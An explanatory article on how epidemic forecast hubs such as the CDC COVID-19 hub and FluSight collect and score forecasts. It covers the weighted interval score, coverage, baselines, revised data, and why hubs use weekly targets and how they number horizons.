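# Weekly horizons in the evaluation of epidemic forecasts

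## How an epidemic forecast is made and scored

An epidemic forecast is a numerical prediction of how much disease a population will see over the coming days or weeks, such as how many influenza patients hospitals in a US state will admit next week or how many COVID-19 deaths a country will report. Health agencies use these forecasts to plan staffing, order supplies and schedule elective surgery. Much of this forecasting is organized through forecast hubs, projects that collect forecasts of the same quantities from many teams in one format, combine them and score them against what happened.

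The organisers of a hub first decide what the teams should predict. The target is the quantity to predict, such as new hospital admissions in one state in one week. The resolution is the length of time that one predicted value covers, here a day or a week. The horizon is how far ahead of the forecast the predicted period lies, in days or in reporting weeks, though hubs differ in where they start counting. Most hubs ask for weekly totals one to four weeks ahead, even where daily data exist, and a model's measured skill depends partly on that choice.

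### From surveillance data to a submission

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is a typical example. According to CDC's *Behind the Model*, every team starts from the same public record of hospital admissions, and some add other data, such as measurements of the virus in wastewater. Some teams use statistical models, which extend patterns in past counts. Others use transmission models, which simulate how infection spreads through a population and how many people end up in hospital. The hub accepts both because teams submit only their forecasts.

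Teams submit each forecast as a set of quantiles. A quantile is a value with a stated probability that the outcome will fall below it. For example, a team that expects roughly 100 admissions in a small state next week might set its median at 100, with the outcome equally likely to fall above or below it. If the team gives a 25% chance to anything below 90 and another 25% to anything above 110, its 50% prediction interval is 90 to 110. If it gives a 5% chance to anything below 70 and another 5% to anything above 140, its 90% interval is 70 to 140. The CDC hub asks for at least 23 quantiles for every state and week. The usual 23 are the median and the endpoints of 11 intervals nested around it.

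In earlier influenza challenges, teams gave a probability to each of a fixed set of bins. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain why COVID-19 forecasts did not use this format. Counts varied so much between places and months, and teams worked under such time pressure, that choosing sensible common bins might not have been feasible, whereas quantiles work at any scale.

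The CDC hub requests predictions for the current week and the three that follow. Part of the current week has already happened, but hospitals have not yet reported it in full. A nowcast is an estimate for a period that is under way, or that is over but incompletely reported. *Key definitions*, a glossary for people who run modelling hubs, likewise emphasizes values that are partially observed or unobserved at the current date.

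After the files pass a format check, the hub combines them into a single forecast, called an ensemble. CDC takes the median of the submitted values at each quantile. If five teams put their 95% quantile at 120, 135, 140, 160 and 900 admissions, the ensemble's 95% quantile is 140. The average would be 291, mostly because of the one team that submitted 900. The median does not protect against an error that most teams share, and CDC warns that an ensemble will reproduce the biases of a dataset that all its members use.

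Hubs also run a deliberately simple baseline model to compare the other forecasts against. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) describes a baseline whose median for every future week equals the latest weekly count, with a spread based on earlier week-to-week changes in the series. A baseline is useful because some targets are harder to forecast than others, so a poor raw score may reflect a difficult season more than a bad model. *Forecastability of infectious disease time series* (White and León, 2026) reports that, after a correction for population size, forecasts generally did better for US states with more regular hospital admission series.

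### The weighted interval score

The outcome is known some weeks later. Suppose the small state admitted 130 people. The team's median was 30 too low, and the outcome fell outside the 50% interval but inside the 90% interval. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines these results into one number, in the units of the target, where lower is better.

It starts from the score of a single interval. Write *l* and *u* for the lower and upper ends, *y* for the outcome, and α for the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the interval, so that α is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.1 for a 90% interval. The interval score is

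IS(α) = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(0, l − y) + (2/α) × max(0, y − u)

The first term is the width of the interval, which is added to the score wherever the outcome falls. The second is a penalty for overprediction, which applies only when the outcome falls below the interval. The third is a penalty for underprediction, which applies only when the outcome falls above it. Both penalties grow with the distance between the outcome and the interval, and they are steeper for intervals with higher nominal coverage. Each admission by which the interval misses adds 4 to the score for a 50% interval and 20 for a 90% interval.

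For a forecast with median *m* and *K* intervals, the WIS is a weighted sum of the error of the median and the interval scores:

WIS = [ ½ × |y − m| + Σₖ (αₖ/2) × IS(αₖ) ] / (K + ½)

In the example *K* is 2.

| Part of the forecast | Error or interval score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 100 | 130 − 100 = 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| 50% interval, 90 to 110 | 20 + 4 × 20 = 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
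| 90% interval, 70 to 140 | 70 + 0 = 70 | 0.05 | 3.5 |

The contributions add up to 43.5. Divided by 2.5, this gives a WIS of 17.4 admissions.

The penalty for a miss is 2/α per admission and the weight is α/2, so the two cancel, and every interval that misses adds exactly the distance by which it missed. The weight also multiplies each interval's width, and it is smallest for the outer intervals, which have to be wide. Of the 17.4, 3.4 comes from width and 14 from underprediction, which includes the error of the median. Evaluators often publish this split, since two models with the same score can fail in opposite ways. The labels can differ between papers, however. Cramer and colleagues and White and León attach the words "underprediction" and "overprediction" to the opposite terms, which affects comparisons of the split but not the total.

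Averaging a separate penalty for each quantile gives the same number. For the quantile at level τ, the penalty is 2τ times the distance between the outcome and the predicted value if the outcome is higher, and 2(1 − τ) times that distance if it is lower. The penalties for the five quantiles in the example are 6, 20, 30, 30 and 1, and their average is again 17.4.

If a forecast consists only of a median, the WIS is the absolute error, which is 30 in this case. The team scored better because its forecast also expressed some uncertainty. With many evenly spaced intervals, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score, an older measure of the distance between a whole predicted distribution and the outcome. Bracher and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between the two scores across 26 influenza models with the usual 23 quantiles.

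The WIS is also a proper score, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe, and gain nothing by making a forecast more cautious or bolder. Other proper scores can rank forecasts differently. The logarithmic score, which the earlier influenza challenges used in some form, depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the value that occurred. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of the hospital beds needed, one centred on 60 and fairly spread out, the other centred on 80 and narrower, when 190 people turn up. The first gets a slightly better logarithmic score, because its long tail made 190 a little less implausible. The second gets a better WIS, 87.8 against 103.9 (lower is better), because its quantiles lay closer to 190. The second was also the better guide for a hospital manager, since preparing for its 95% quantile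 would have meant 128 beds instead of 118. Bracher and colleagues concede that the harsher logarithmic score may be the right choice where a single badly wrong forecast would have severe consequences. However, most hub forecasts are reported as quantiles, and nobody can compute the logarithmic score from those without guessing the shape of the tails.

### Coverage

Most evaluations report the WIS alongside a simpler measure, coverage, which is the share of outcomes that fall inside a prediction interval of a stated level. Over many weeks and places, a well calibrated model's 50% intervals should contain about half of the outcomes, and its 90% intervals about nine in ten. A model was overconfident if its coverage is lower than this, and its intervals were wider than necessary if its coverage is higher.

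Good coverage is easy to achieve without making a useful forecast. An interval from zero to the state's population, for example, will contain every outcome. A forecaster with no skill can even achieve exactly 90% coverage by issuing an absurdly wide interval nine times out of ten and an absurdly narrow one the tenth time. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022), a guide to scoring software that many hubs use, therefore repeats a rule from the statistical literature that forecasts should be as narrow as possible, subject to calibration. The WIS accounts for both by penalizing wide intervals as well as outcomes that fall outside them. If the team in the example had kept its median of 100 but widened its 50% interval to 50–150 and its 90% interval to 0–300, both intervals would have contained the outcome of 130, but the WIS would have risen from 17.4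 to 22.

Real evaluations show this. In the US data on COVID-19 deaths that Cramer and colleagues analysed, the baseline and the ensemble had similar coverage. Their 50% intervals contained 51% and 53% of outcomes respectively, and their 95% intervals contained 88% and 90%. The ensemble's error was nonetheless 39% lower. Bracher and colleagues describe a case from the 2016/17 influenza season in which coverage and the WIS rank two models differently. The 80% intervals of one model, a seasonal time-series method, contained 88% of outcomes, fairly close to the target. Those of the other, which estimated its distribution from similar past situations, contained all of them. The second model still had the lower WIS, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35, because the two models' intervals were of similar width on average and the time-series method was penalised more for its misses.

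### Relative WIS

A WIS of 17.4 admissions would be good in a state that admits thousands of patients a week and poor in one that usually admits 20. Evaluators therefore divide a model's average WIS by the baseline's on the same targets, which gives a relative WIS. A value of 1 means the model did no better than the baseline. The ensemble of COVID-19 death forecasts that Cramer and colleagues studied had a relative WIS of 0.61, which is 39% lower than the baseline.

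The division is simple when all teams forecast the same weeks and places, but they rarely do. Teams join late, skip holidays or cover only some states. Because scores rise and fall with the size of the epidemic, a team that misses the worst weeks gets a misleadingly good average. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The influence of ensemble size and composition* when they compared ensembles that existed on different dates, and they used the field's standard remedy, a pairwise tournament.

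For each pair of models, the procedure keeps only the forecasts that both made and divides the mean score of one by the mean score of the other. A model's relative skill is the geometric mean of all its ratios, which is the *M*th root of their product, where *M* is the number of models and the model's ratio with itself counts as 1. Dividing every model's relative skill by the baseline's sets the baseline to 1.

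In an invented season with equal numbers of quiet and busy weeks, the baseline has a mean WIS of 10 in the quiet weeks and 50 in the busy ones. Model A scores 8 and 30. Model B forecasts only the quiet weeks and scores 9. The plain averages are 30 for the baseline, 19 for A and 9 for B, which puts B far ahead even though A did better in the weeks they both forecast and B beat the baseline there by only 10%. The tournament gives A a scaled relative WIS of 0.68 and B one of 0.83, which correctly ranks A ahead of B.

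B's score of 0.83 is partly an estimate. It is better than the 0.90 B earned against the baseline directly, because B did respectably against A, and A did well in weeks that B did not forecast. The fewer forecasts two models have in common, the more the result depends on this kind of inference. Bosse and colleagues advise comparing only models that supplied at least half of the possible forecasts, and Cramer and colleagues required eligible submissions in 60% of the weeks.

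*Mind the Baseline* tested ten kinds of baseline, or reference model, on data from COVID-19 and influenza hubs and reports that the choice profoundly affects the evaluation. A relative WIS of 0.8 against one hub's baseline therefore doesn't represent the same performance as 0.8 against another's. Small differences in score can also be unreliable even when they are based on many forecasts. When a model is wrong about one week, it tends to be wrong in many states and at several horizons at once, so its errors are far from independent. Bosse and colleagues warn that the usual significance tests will therefore find differences too readily.

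### Scoring on the log scale

The WIS is in the units of the target, so populous places and weeks with high counts dominate any average of scores. Cramer and colleagues left the US national forecasts out of their averages for this reason. Bracher and colleagues think a score should generally penalize larger absolute errors more, because they consider predicting 200 deaths when 400 occur a worse failure than predicting 2 when 4 occur.

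Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, argue for also computing the WIS from the logarithms of the predicted quantiles and the outcome. Differences between logarithms correspond to ratios, so this score measures relative error. The forecast in the worked example scores about 0.15 on the log scale, roughly a 15% error. Multiplying every number in the example by ten raises the ordinary WIS to 174, while the WIS on the log scale stays at about 0.15.

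Their main argument for scoring on the log scale comes from how epidemics grow. Suppose a state has 100 cases and the count doubles to 200 over the forecast period. One team predicted no growth, hence 100, and another predicted two doublings, hence 400. Both were off by one doubling, so their errors are equal on the log scale. On the count scale, the first is off by 100 and the second by 200, so the cautious team receives half the penalty. Scoring only counts therefore gives models a light penalty for missing the start of a wave, when numbers are still low and a warning would be most useful.

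Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts of cases and deaths that seven models had made for 32 European countries between March 2021 and December 2022. For any single target, the models ranked in much the same order on both scales, but the overall rankings, based on average scores, changed considerably, and more so at longer horizons. The new scale penalized overshooting a peak less and missing an upswing more. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both scales. The baseline for cases dropped in the rankings because its intervals often reached down to zero, which is extremely far from any positive count in relative terms.

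The method works least well for small counts. Zero has no logarithm, so evaluators usually add 1 to every value first. Even then, predicting one admission when four arrive is penalized more than predicting 1,000 when 2,000 arrive, and few health officials would consider it the worse error. Evaluators must also take the logarithms before scoring. Taking the logarithm of the finished score instead makes the scoring rule improper. In a simulation by the same group, forecasters did best under such a rule by understating their uncertainty by about a tenth. The original scale measures how many patients a forecast was off by, and the log scale measures how well it predicted the growth of the epidemic. A ranking that holds on both scales deserves more trust than one that appears on only one.

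### Real-time forecasts and revised data

All of these scores assume that the forecaster did not know the outcome. A real-time forecast meets this condition because the team submits it before the period in question is over or fully reported, and can use only the data that exist that day. Hubs enforce this rule fairly closely. Of the 3,555 submissions that Cramer and colleagues evaluated, teams had filed or updated 230 more than a day after the deadline, and each time they had to attest that they were correcting a mistake and had used no later data.

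A retrospective forecast is one that a researcher produces afterwards for a past date, usually to test a new method. Researchers can try many variants with little effort, but knowledge of the outcome can influence the forecasts in several ways. The researcher may tune a setting until the forecasts match what happened, or train on data that nobody had at the time. Becker and colleagues guarded against both problems in a retrospective test of whether an ensemble of recently successful models would have beaten an ensemble of all models. When they picked the successful models for a given date, they left out the latest two-week-ahead forecasts, whose outcomes were still in the future on that date. They also did not search for the length of track record that would have worked best, and instead chose four weeks because an earlier study had used three.

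Data revision, the change to a published count as late or corrected reports arrive, causes a subtler leak. baselinenowcast's *Modular workflow demonstration*, a tutorial for a nowcasting package, uses German COVID-19 records that carry the dates of both the positive test and the report. It estimates the eventual counts from the reports that had arrived by 1 August 2021, then checks the estimates against the records as they stood on 1 October. Such revisions can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose hospitals admitted 110 people two weeks ago and 120 last week, but only 100 of last week's admissions have reached the database. A team working in real time sees a decline, while a researcher who downloads the same series a year later sees a rise. A model that starts from the later version has an advantage that no real forecaster had. Fair retrospective tests therefore use real-time data, meaning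 archived copies of the data as they stood on each forecast date.

Revisions also affect the observed outcomes that forecasts are scored against, so evaluators must choose which version of the data to use. Cramer and colleagues used the data as of 16 November 2021 and ignored counts first published in the preceding two weeks, which were still likely to change. Some irregularities are never corrected. When a state adds a backlog of old deaths to a single week, the baseline model carries the spike forward and scores badly, which makes every other model look better by comparison. Corrections occasionally make a weekly count negative; Cramer and colleagues found 11 such cases and did not score them. Bosse and colleagues removed anomalies that made up about 13% of all observations in their European data.

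## Why most hubs ask for weekly forecasts, and what they require

Hub organisers rarely explain why they ask for weekly totals. The University of Massachusetts Amherst and CDC ran the original US COVID-19 Forecast Hub from April 2020 to May 2024, and its rules define weekly targets for cases and deaths without giving a reason. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub did the same in its rules, *Targets and horizons*, while noting that the source data were daily. CDC now runs its own COVID-19 hub and FluSight, an influenza forecasting challenge. It explains their shared format and their deadline, but not why the forecasts are weekly. Most of the reasons must therefore be inferred from the data and from how hubs work.

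### The epidemiological week

Weekly forecasts use the epidemiological week, the standard reporting week of public health surveillance. It runs from Sunday to Saturday in the United States and from Monday to Sunday under the ISO calendar, the international standard. Both systems number the weeks of the year and assign a week that straddles New Year to the year that contains at least four of its days. Because the weeks start on different days, the numbers sometimes differ. In 2026, US week 44 ran from 1 to 7 November, while ISO week 44 ran from 26 October to 1 November.

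Much surveillance data is reported weekly. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) for week 44 came out on Friday 13 November, six days after the week ended. Where only weekly figures exist, organisers have to ask for weekly forecasts, because they would have no daily outcomes to score daily ones against.

The COVID-19 hubs could choose between daily and weekly forecasts. The original US hub took cases and deaths from Johns Hopkins University, which published running totals every day. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hub calculated each weekly count by subtracting one Saturday's total from the next. Weekly publication of data therefore explains the format of influenza forecasts much better than that of COVID-19 forecasts.

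### The influenza precedent

A more likely explanation for 2020 is that the organisers reused a format they already knew. The Massachusetts group that founded the COVID-19 Forecast Hub had worked with CDC on FluSight since 2015, and in 2019 it became one of two CDC-funded national influenza forecasting centres. The European hub reused the structure of the US dataset. It also adopted the US week, Sunday to Saturday, instead of the ISO week, probably mainly to keep the two hubs compatible.

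In the rules of CDC's *COVID-19 Forecast Hub*, the organisers explain that they changed the earlier COVID-19 format to align it with FluSight. Both US hubs now use weekly hospital admissions, the same range of horizons and the same file standard. This explains why the format spread, but not whether it is a good one. The arguments on its merits start with how health systems report.

### Day-of-week effects

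Daily counts rise and fall within the week partly because laboratories, hospitals and registries process fewer records at weekends. Gallagher, Creswell and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series*, measured this weekly pattern in COVID-19 data from 200 countries. They divided each day's count by the average of the seven days centred on it, so a value of 0.5 means half that average. They then compared the countries' average weekly profiles using principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset.

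The main pattern, accounting for 36% of the variation, was a shortfall on Saturday and Sunday that countries made up during the week. A surge on Mondays accounted for another 30% and separated countries such as Sudan, which caught up mostly in one day, from countries such as Japan, which caught up over the whole working week. In Israel, where the weekend is Friday and Saturday, counts were low on those days.

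Gallagher and colleagues could also check whether the cycle came from the disease or from reporting, because UK authorities published COVID-19 deaths both by the date each death entered the national database and by the date on the death certificate. The deaths by database date had a strong weekly cycle, with a test statistic of 356 for the differences between weekdays. For deaths by certificate date, the statistic was 6, well within what chance would produce (p = 0.42). People were dying at much the same rate on every day of the week, and the cycle came from how their deaths were registered.

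US data on deaths are consistent with this. *Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data* found a weekly cycle in the national counts, which were organized by reporting date, but none in deaths in New York City and Los Angeles when they were organized by date of death.

Case counts are harder to interpret. *Periodic Oscillations in Daily Reported Infections and Deaths for Coronavirus Disease 2019* reports that the share of tests that came back positive also oscillated. More testing on weekdays would not obviously cause that, so transmission might vary within the week. The New York and Los Angeles data do not support that idea, since the positive share had no clear weekly cycle there. Gallagher and colleagues nonetheless accept that people's habits in seeking tests may affect case counts separately from reporting delays.

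The size of the effect also depends on what is counted. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, authorities were 2.0 to 2.3 times as likely to report a test on a weekday as on a Sunday, while deaths varied little by day of the week, according to *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects in COVID-19 Surveillance Data*. Gallagher and colleagues did not analyse hospital admissions, the main target of the current US hubs, so the figures for cases and deaths may not apply to admissions.

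A weekly total removes a regular weekly cycle because it contains each day of the week once. Suppose a state has 100 new cases every day but reports only 70 on Saturday and 60 on Sunday. It adds the missing 70 to Monday's count, which is then 170, almost three times Sunday's, although the epidemic has not changed. The total from Sunday to Saturday is still 700. The 30 cases held over from Saturday fall into the next week, but the previous Saturday's 30 replace them.

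Holidays upset this balance. If the state reports nothing on one Saturday, that week's total is 630 and the next week's is 770, an apparent rise of 22%. Weekly totals also don't correct for long delays. Alaimo Di Loro, Divino and colleagues (2021), in *Nowcasting COVID‐19 incidence indicators during the Italian first outbreak*, report that Italy counted deaths on the day of notification, which could be weeks after they occurred. A death notified that late is counted in the wrong week.

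There are other ways to handle the weekly reporting cycle besides summing. Several governments smoothed their data with a rolling average, but Gallagher and colleagues note that this delays the appearance of new trends. A model can also estimate the cycle directly. In *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers*, Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski (2026) multiply each day's expected count by a factor for its weekday. They fit the seven factors together with the curve of infections and fix the factors' geometric mean at 1, so that the factors redistribute cases within the week without changing the overall level.

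Day-of-week effects are therefore a good reason for caution with daily counts, but they do not make daily forecasting impossible. With a weekly target, teams do not have to model local reporting habits, and evaluators do not end up rewarding skill at it. None of the three COVID-19 hubs gives this in its rules as a reason for using weekly targets.

### Small daily counts

Daily numbers would be noisy even with perfect reporting. A common starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a given rate. Its standard deviation is the square root of its mean. If a small state expects 14 admissions a week, or two a day, then

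- the standard deviation of the daily count is √2 ≈ 1.4, or 71% of the mean
- the standard deviation of the weekly count is √14 ≈ 3.7, or 27% of the mean.

Even a forecaster who knew the true rate would see no admissions on about one day in seven, and four or more on another one in seven. The weekly total would fall between 10 and 18 most of the time. Summing over seven days divides the relative noise by √7, about 2.6, whatever the size of the state. This helps most where counts are low, since the relative noise in daily counts is only 7% in a state with 200 admissions a day.

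Real counts usually vary more than this. For example, outbreaks in nursing homes produce clusters of admissions, and if a cluster lasts several days, summing over the week smooths the counts less. The argument for weekly totals still holds for small places, but it is again an inference, since it does not appear in the hubs' rules. Weekly totals also leave out changes within the week that a daily series might show.

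### The weekly cycle and the common target

Hubs run on a weekly timetable. Teams sent their forecasts to the original US COVID-19 Forecast Hub by Monday, and the hub put its ensemble online on Tuesday morning. CDC staff then reviewed the forecasts and updated the agency's public page on Thursday, according to the hub. Weekly forecasts fit easily into this routine, and officials who hold a weekly briefing may have little use for a separate number for each day.

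However, a weekly deadline makes weekly targets convenient but not necessary, because how often teams submit forecasts does not determine the length of time each number covers. The original hub used the same Monday deadline for hospital admissions, which teams forecast by the day.

The ensemble has a stricter requirement, that every team forecast the same quantity. Without this, a hub cannot take the median of all submitted 95% quantiles. Converting between daily and weekly forecasts afterwards seldom works, because a weekly forecast does not show how the total divides between days, and daily quantiles do not add up to weekly ones. If a team gives each day a 5% chance of exceeding 20 admissions, the chance that the week exceeds 140 is usually well below 5%, since seven such high days rarely fall in the same week. The exact chance depends on how strongly the daily counts are correlated, which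 daily quantiles do not show.

Cramer and colleagues say the US dataset was meant to provide standardized and comparable forecasts, partly so that researchers could build ensembles. This reason, given by the organisers themselves, supports any common resolution, daily or weekly. The hub's early history fits this goal well. In April 2020, hub staff downloaded forecasts that teams had published online and converted them to one format. The hub then stored death forecasts by both day and week, but built ensembles only from the weekly ones. It soon dropped the daily death targets, on 6 June 2020 according to the technical rules and in July according to the dataset paper. The rules give no reason for the removal.

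The amount of data may have been one reason for choosing weekly forecasts. With 23 quantiles, a four-week forecast for one state requires 92 numbers if it is weekly and 644 if it is daily. The hub limited case forecasts to seven quantiles and eight weeks because they covered more than 3,000 counties. Even so, it had collected more than 92 million predictions by May 2022.

### How US hospital data became weekly

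For US hospital admissions, the available data have since largely determined whether forecasts are daily or weekly. From 2 September 2020 to 30 April 2024, hospitals had to report COVID-19 data to the federal government as a condition of taking part in Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes. CDC's *NHSN Hospital Respiratory Data (HRD) Reporting* (2024) gives these dates and describes the system that followed. The earlier data included an admission count for each day, although by the end hospitals were sending a week of daily counts at once. After April 2024, reporting was voluntary for six months.

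A new mandate took effect on 1 November 2024. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the insurance programmes, had proposed to require daily values again. After a public consultation it added an alternative, which CMS's *Updates to the Condition of Participation (CoP) Requirements for Hospitals* (2024) explains. A hospital may now report new admissions in either of two ways:

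- a separate count for each day from Sunday to Saturday, which CDC's system adds up
- a single total for the same seven days.

Either way, the data are due by the end of the following Tuesday. CDC told hospitals in its training slides, *NHSN Hospital Respiratory Data* (2024), that this weekly deadline would stay the same, so the 2024 change was to the resolution of the required data. The mandate covers COVID-19, influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), with admissions split into seven age groups. For occupied beds and current patients, hospitals need to report only Wednesday's figures. CMS checks compliance in four-week blocks and can eventually remove a hospital from Medicare if it ignores repeated warnings.

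The stated reason for the weekly option was to reduce the burden on hospitals. The totals in CDC's notice *Proposed Data Collection Submitted for Public Comment and Recommendations* (May 2026) work out to about 175 hours a year for a hospital that types in the weekly form and about 353 for one that types in the daily form. For hospitals that upload a spreadsheet, the figures are about 25 hours for the weekly form and 176 for the daily form.

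The same notice lists roughly 6,400 expected respondents for the weekly form and 2,700 for the daily one. The split is almost exactly 70 to 30 for each of the three methods of submission, so it looks more like a planning assumption than a count of how hospitals report. The notice does confirm that both forms were still in use in 2026. As long as some hospitals send only a weekly total, nobody can compile a complete daily count of admissions for the country, and a hub scoring daily forecasts against this dataset would have to exclude those hospitals.

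Most hubs had chosen weekly forecasts years earlier, so this cannot be why they first did so. But CDC could not return to daily national admission forecasts just by changing its hubs' rules, because CMS would first have to require daily data again. CMS has kept the option to revise its requirements as health needs and technology change.

### What teams have to submit

The requirement for weekly forecasts applies to the submitted file, not to the model behind it. A team could therefore model each day separately, simulate many possible courses of the epidemic, add up the daily values for each week in each simulation, and submit the quantiles of those totals. The European hub even recommended its daily source data as a basis for forecasting.

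The original hub required each forecast file to have exactly seven columns and accepted only exact target names, such as "1 wk ahead inc death" (new deaths in the week). Teams that gave quantiles had to supply the full set.

Hubs are much more flexible about coverage. The European hub did not require teams to forecast every target or horizon, and let them choose any combination of countries. It focused on forecasts one to four weeks ahead but accepted them for up to 20 weeks ahead. CDC's current COVID-19 hub encourages but does not require teams to cover all horizons and locations. Teams must supply quantiles of hospital admissions for every location and week they cover. They may also submit sample trajectories, which are simulated paths through all the weeks, and forecasts of the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19, a target the hub added in June 2025.

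Still, the original COVID-19 Forecast Hub included a model in an ensemble only if the model covered every horizon of that ensemble. For the four-week ensemble of hospital admissions, this meant all 28 days. If a team trusted its model for only two weeks, it could submit the first 14 days, and the hub would store them but leave them out of the four-week ensemble.

### When "one week ahead" ends

Hubs agree on the length of the week but differ in how they number the weeks ahead. In the original US hub, a forecast dated Sunday or Monday counted the week that had just begun as one week ahead, while a forecast dated Tuesday to Saturday counted the following week. Cramer and colleagues give an example from October 2020, in which every forecast submitted from Tuesday 6 October to Monday 12 October had the same one-week-ahead target, the week that ended on Saturday 17 October. That Saturday was 11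 days away for forecasts submitted on the Tuesday but only five days away for those submitted on the Monday.

The European hub worded its rule differently, but the rule produces the same dates. The hub warned that teams submitting on days other than Monday would be at a disadvantage because they had less information about the same target. These dates are easy to get wrong. An example in the hub's own instructions mistakenly ends the week from 26 February 2023 on Sunday 5 March, although a US week would have ended on Saturday 4 March.

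The current US hubs attach the label to a reference date instead. FluSight sets its deadline at 11 p.m. Eastern Time on Wednesday, because CDC releases hospital admission data that day, and the reference date is the Saturday that follows. CDC's COVID-19 hub uses the same scheme. Horizon 0 is the week that ends on the reference date, and the end of any other target week is

end date = reference date + 7 days × horizon

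The horizons run from −1 to 3. At horizon −1, teams predict the final count for a week that is already over. CDC publishes a preliminary figure for that week on Wednesday and the official one on Friday, so teams are mainly predicting how much late reports will change the preliminary figure.

The table gives the labels for forecasts submitted on each hub's usual day.

| Target week | Original US hub, Monday | European hub, Monday | Current US hubs, Wednesday |
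|---|---|---|---|
| Last completed week | 0 (not a target) | 0 (optional) | −1 |
| Week under way | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Next week | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two weeks after the current one | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Three weeks after the current one | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The timeline below applies both numbering rules to the same two weeks in October 2026. An "o" marks the submission day, and each digit marks the Saturday that ends the week with that label. The European hub's dates match those of the original US rule.

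```
October 2026              Su Mo Tu We Th Fr Sa Su Mo Tu We Th Fr Sa
                          18 19 20 21 22 23 24 25 26 27 28 29 30 31
Original rule, Monday         o--------------1                       5 days
Original rule, Tuesday           o--------------------------------1  11 days
Current rule, Wednesday             o--------0--------------------1  10 days
```

The number of days on the right is the time from submission to the end of the week labelled 1. It can change even within one hub. Over Christmas 2025, CDC extended the deadline for the reference date of 27 December to Monday 29 December. By then, the week at horizon 0 had been over for two days, and the week at horizon 1 ended five days after the deadline instead of the usual ten.

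These differences matter when comparing results across hubs. Forecasts generally get worse the further ahead they look, so a model from the current COVID-19 hub would look unfairly weak if an evaluator compared its horizon 1 forecasts with the original hub's "one week ahead" forecasts. Horizon 0 is the closer match because it refers to the week in progress at submission, as "one week ahead" did for forecasts submitted to the original hub on a Monday. The submission files record the end date of each target week as well as its label, so an evaluator can match forecasts by the number of days between submission and that date, and by the last day of data that each team had.

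## FluSight: influenza forecasts in the United States

FluSight began in the 2013/14 season, more than six years before the first COVID-19 hub, and teams have submitted weekly values throughout. The main target was the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness before the pandemic, and has been hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza since the 2021/22 season. The score, the baseline and the meaning of "one week ahead" also changed, so results from the two periods are not directly comparable.

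CDC set up the challenge because existing forecasts were hard to use. According to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, many influenza models existed in the early 2010s, but most researchers published their results months or years after the fact, and they used different targets and measures of success. CDC gave everyone the same targets and a weekly deadline. It has run the challenge every season since, except in 2020/21, when there was very little influenza.

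### Doctor visits, onset and peak

Influenza-like illness (ILI) is a fever with a cough or sore throat, whatever the cause. Each week, clinics across the country report the percentage of their patients who have it. CDC weights the reports by state population and publishes one figure for the nation and one for each of ten federal regions. The public series goes back to 1997/98, so modellers had many past seasons to learn from.

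Each week, teams forecast the ILI percentage for the four weeks after the latest published one. They also forecast three features of the whole season:

- the onset week, which is the first of at least three consecutive weeks above a threshold that CDC sets for each region
- the peak week
- the peak intensity, meaning the highest weekly percentage.

CDC used a modified logarithmic score, based on the probability that a model gave to values within half a percentage point of the observed ILI figure, or within one week of the observed onset or peak. Evaluators average the logarithms of these probabilities and exponentiate the result to get the geometric mean. Higher scores are better. A model that gave the right range a probability of 0.5 one week and 0.125 the next scores 0.25, less than the ordinary average of 0.31, because low probabilities reduce a geometric mean more. Public health officials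 chose the tolerance to reflect a level of accuracy that matters in practice, but because of it the score is not strictly proper. The tolerance is also easier to meet in quiet weeks, when ILI barely changes, than near a peak.

*Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* reports the results of an early round with 14 models from 11 teams. Forecasts of peak intensity and the next few weeks did best, while skill was generally low for the timing of the onset and peak.

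### Seven seasons and 22 models

A single season is a small sample because its epidemic tends to be similar in all regions. *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* (Reich, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) therefore compared 22 models from five research groups over the seven seasons from 2010/11 to 2016/17. The groups produced 233 weekly forecast files per model retrospectively, but trained each forecast only on data from before the forecast date. From 2014/15 onwards, they could use archived real-time data. For earlier seasons, some of the original figures were no longer retrievable, so the groups approximated the data a forecaster would have had.

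The baseline was a historical average for the time of year and used no data from the current season. A transmission model from Columbia University had the best average score for the weekly targets. The table gives its score at each horizon and the averages for the three best statistical models and the three best transmission models.

| Label | Week it referred to | Best model | Statistical models | Transmission models |
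|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week ahead | Last completed week | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 2 weeks ahead | Week under way | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 3 weeks ahead | Next week | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 4 weeks ahead | The week after that | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The labels are misleading because of the reporting delay. When teams made a forecast, the newest ILI figure was for the week before the last completed one. "One week ahead" of that figure was the week that had just ended, and "two weeks ahead" was the week in progress, so Reich and colleagues call both nowcasts. Only the last two rows of the table are forecasts of the future. In FluSight's current numbering, the old one-week-ahead target would be horizon −1, although teams today have a preliminary count for that week, whereas ILI teams had no official figure.

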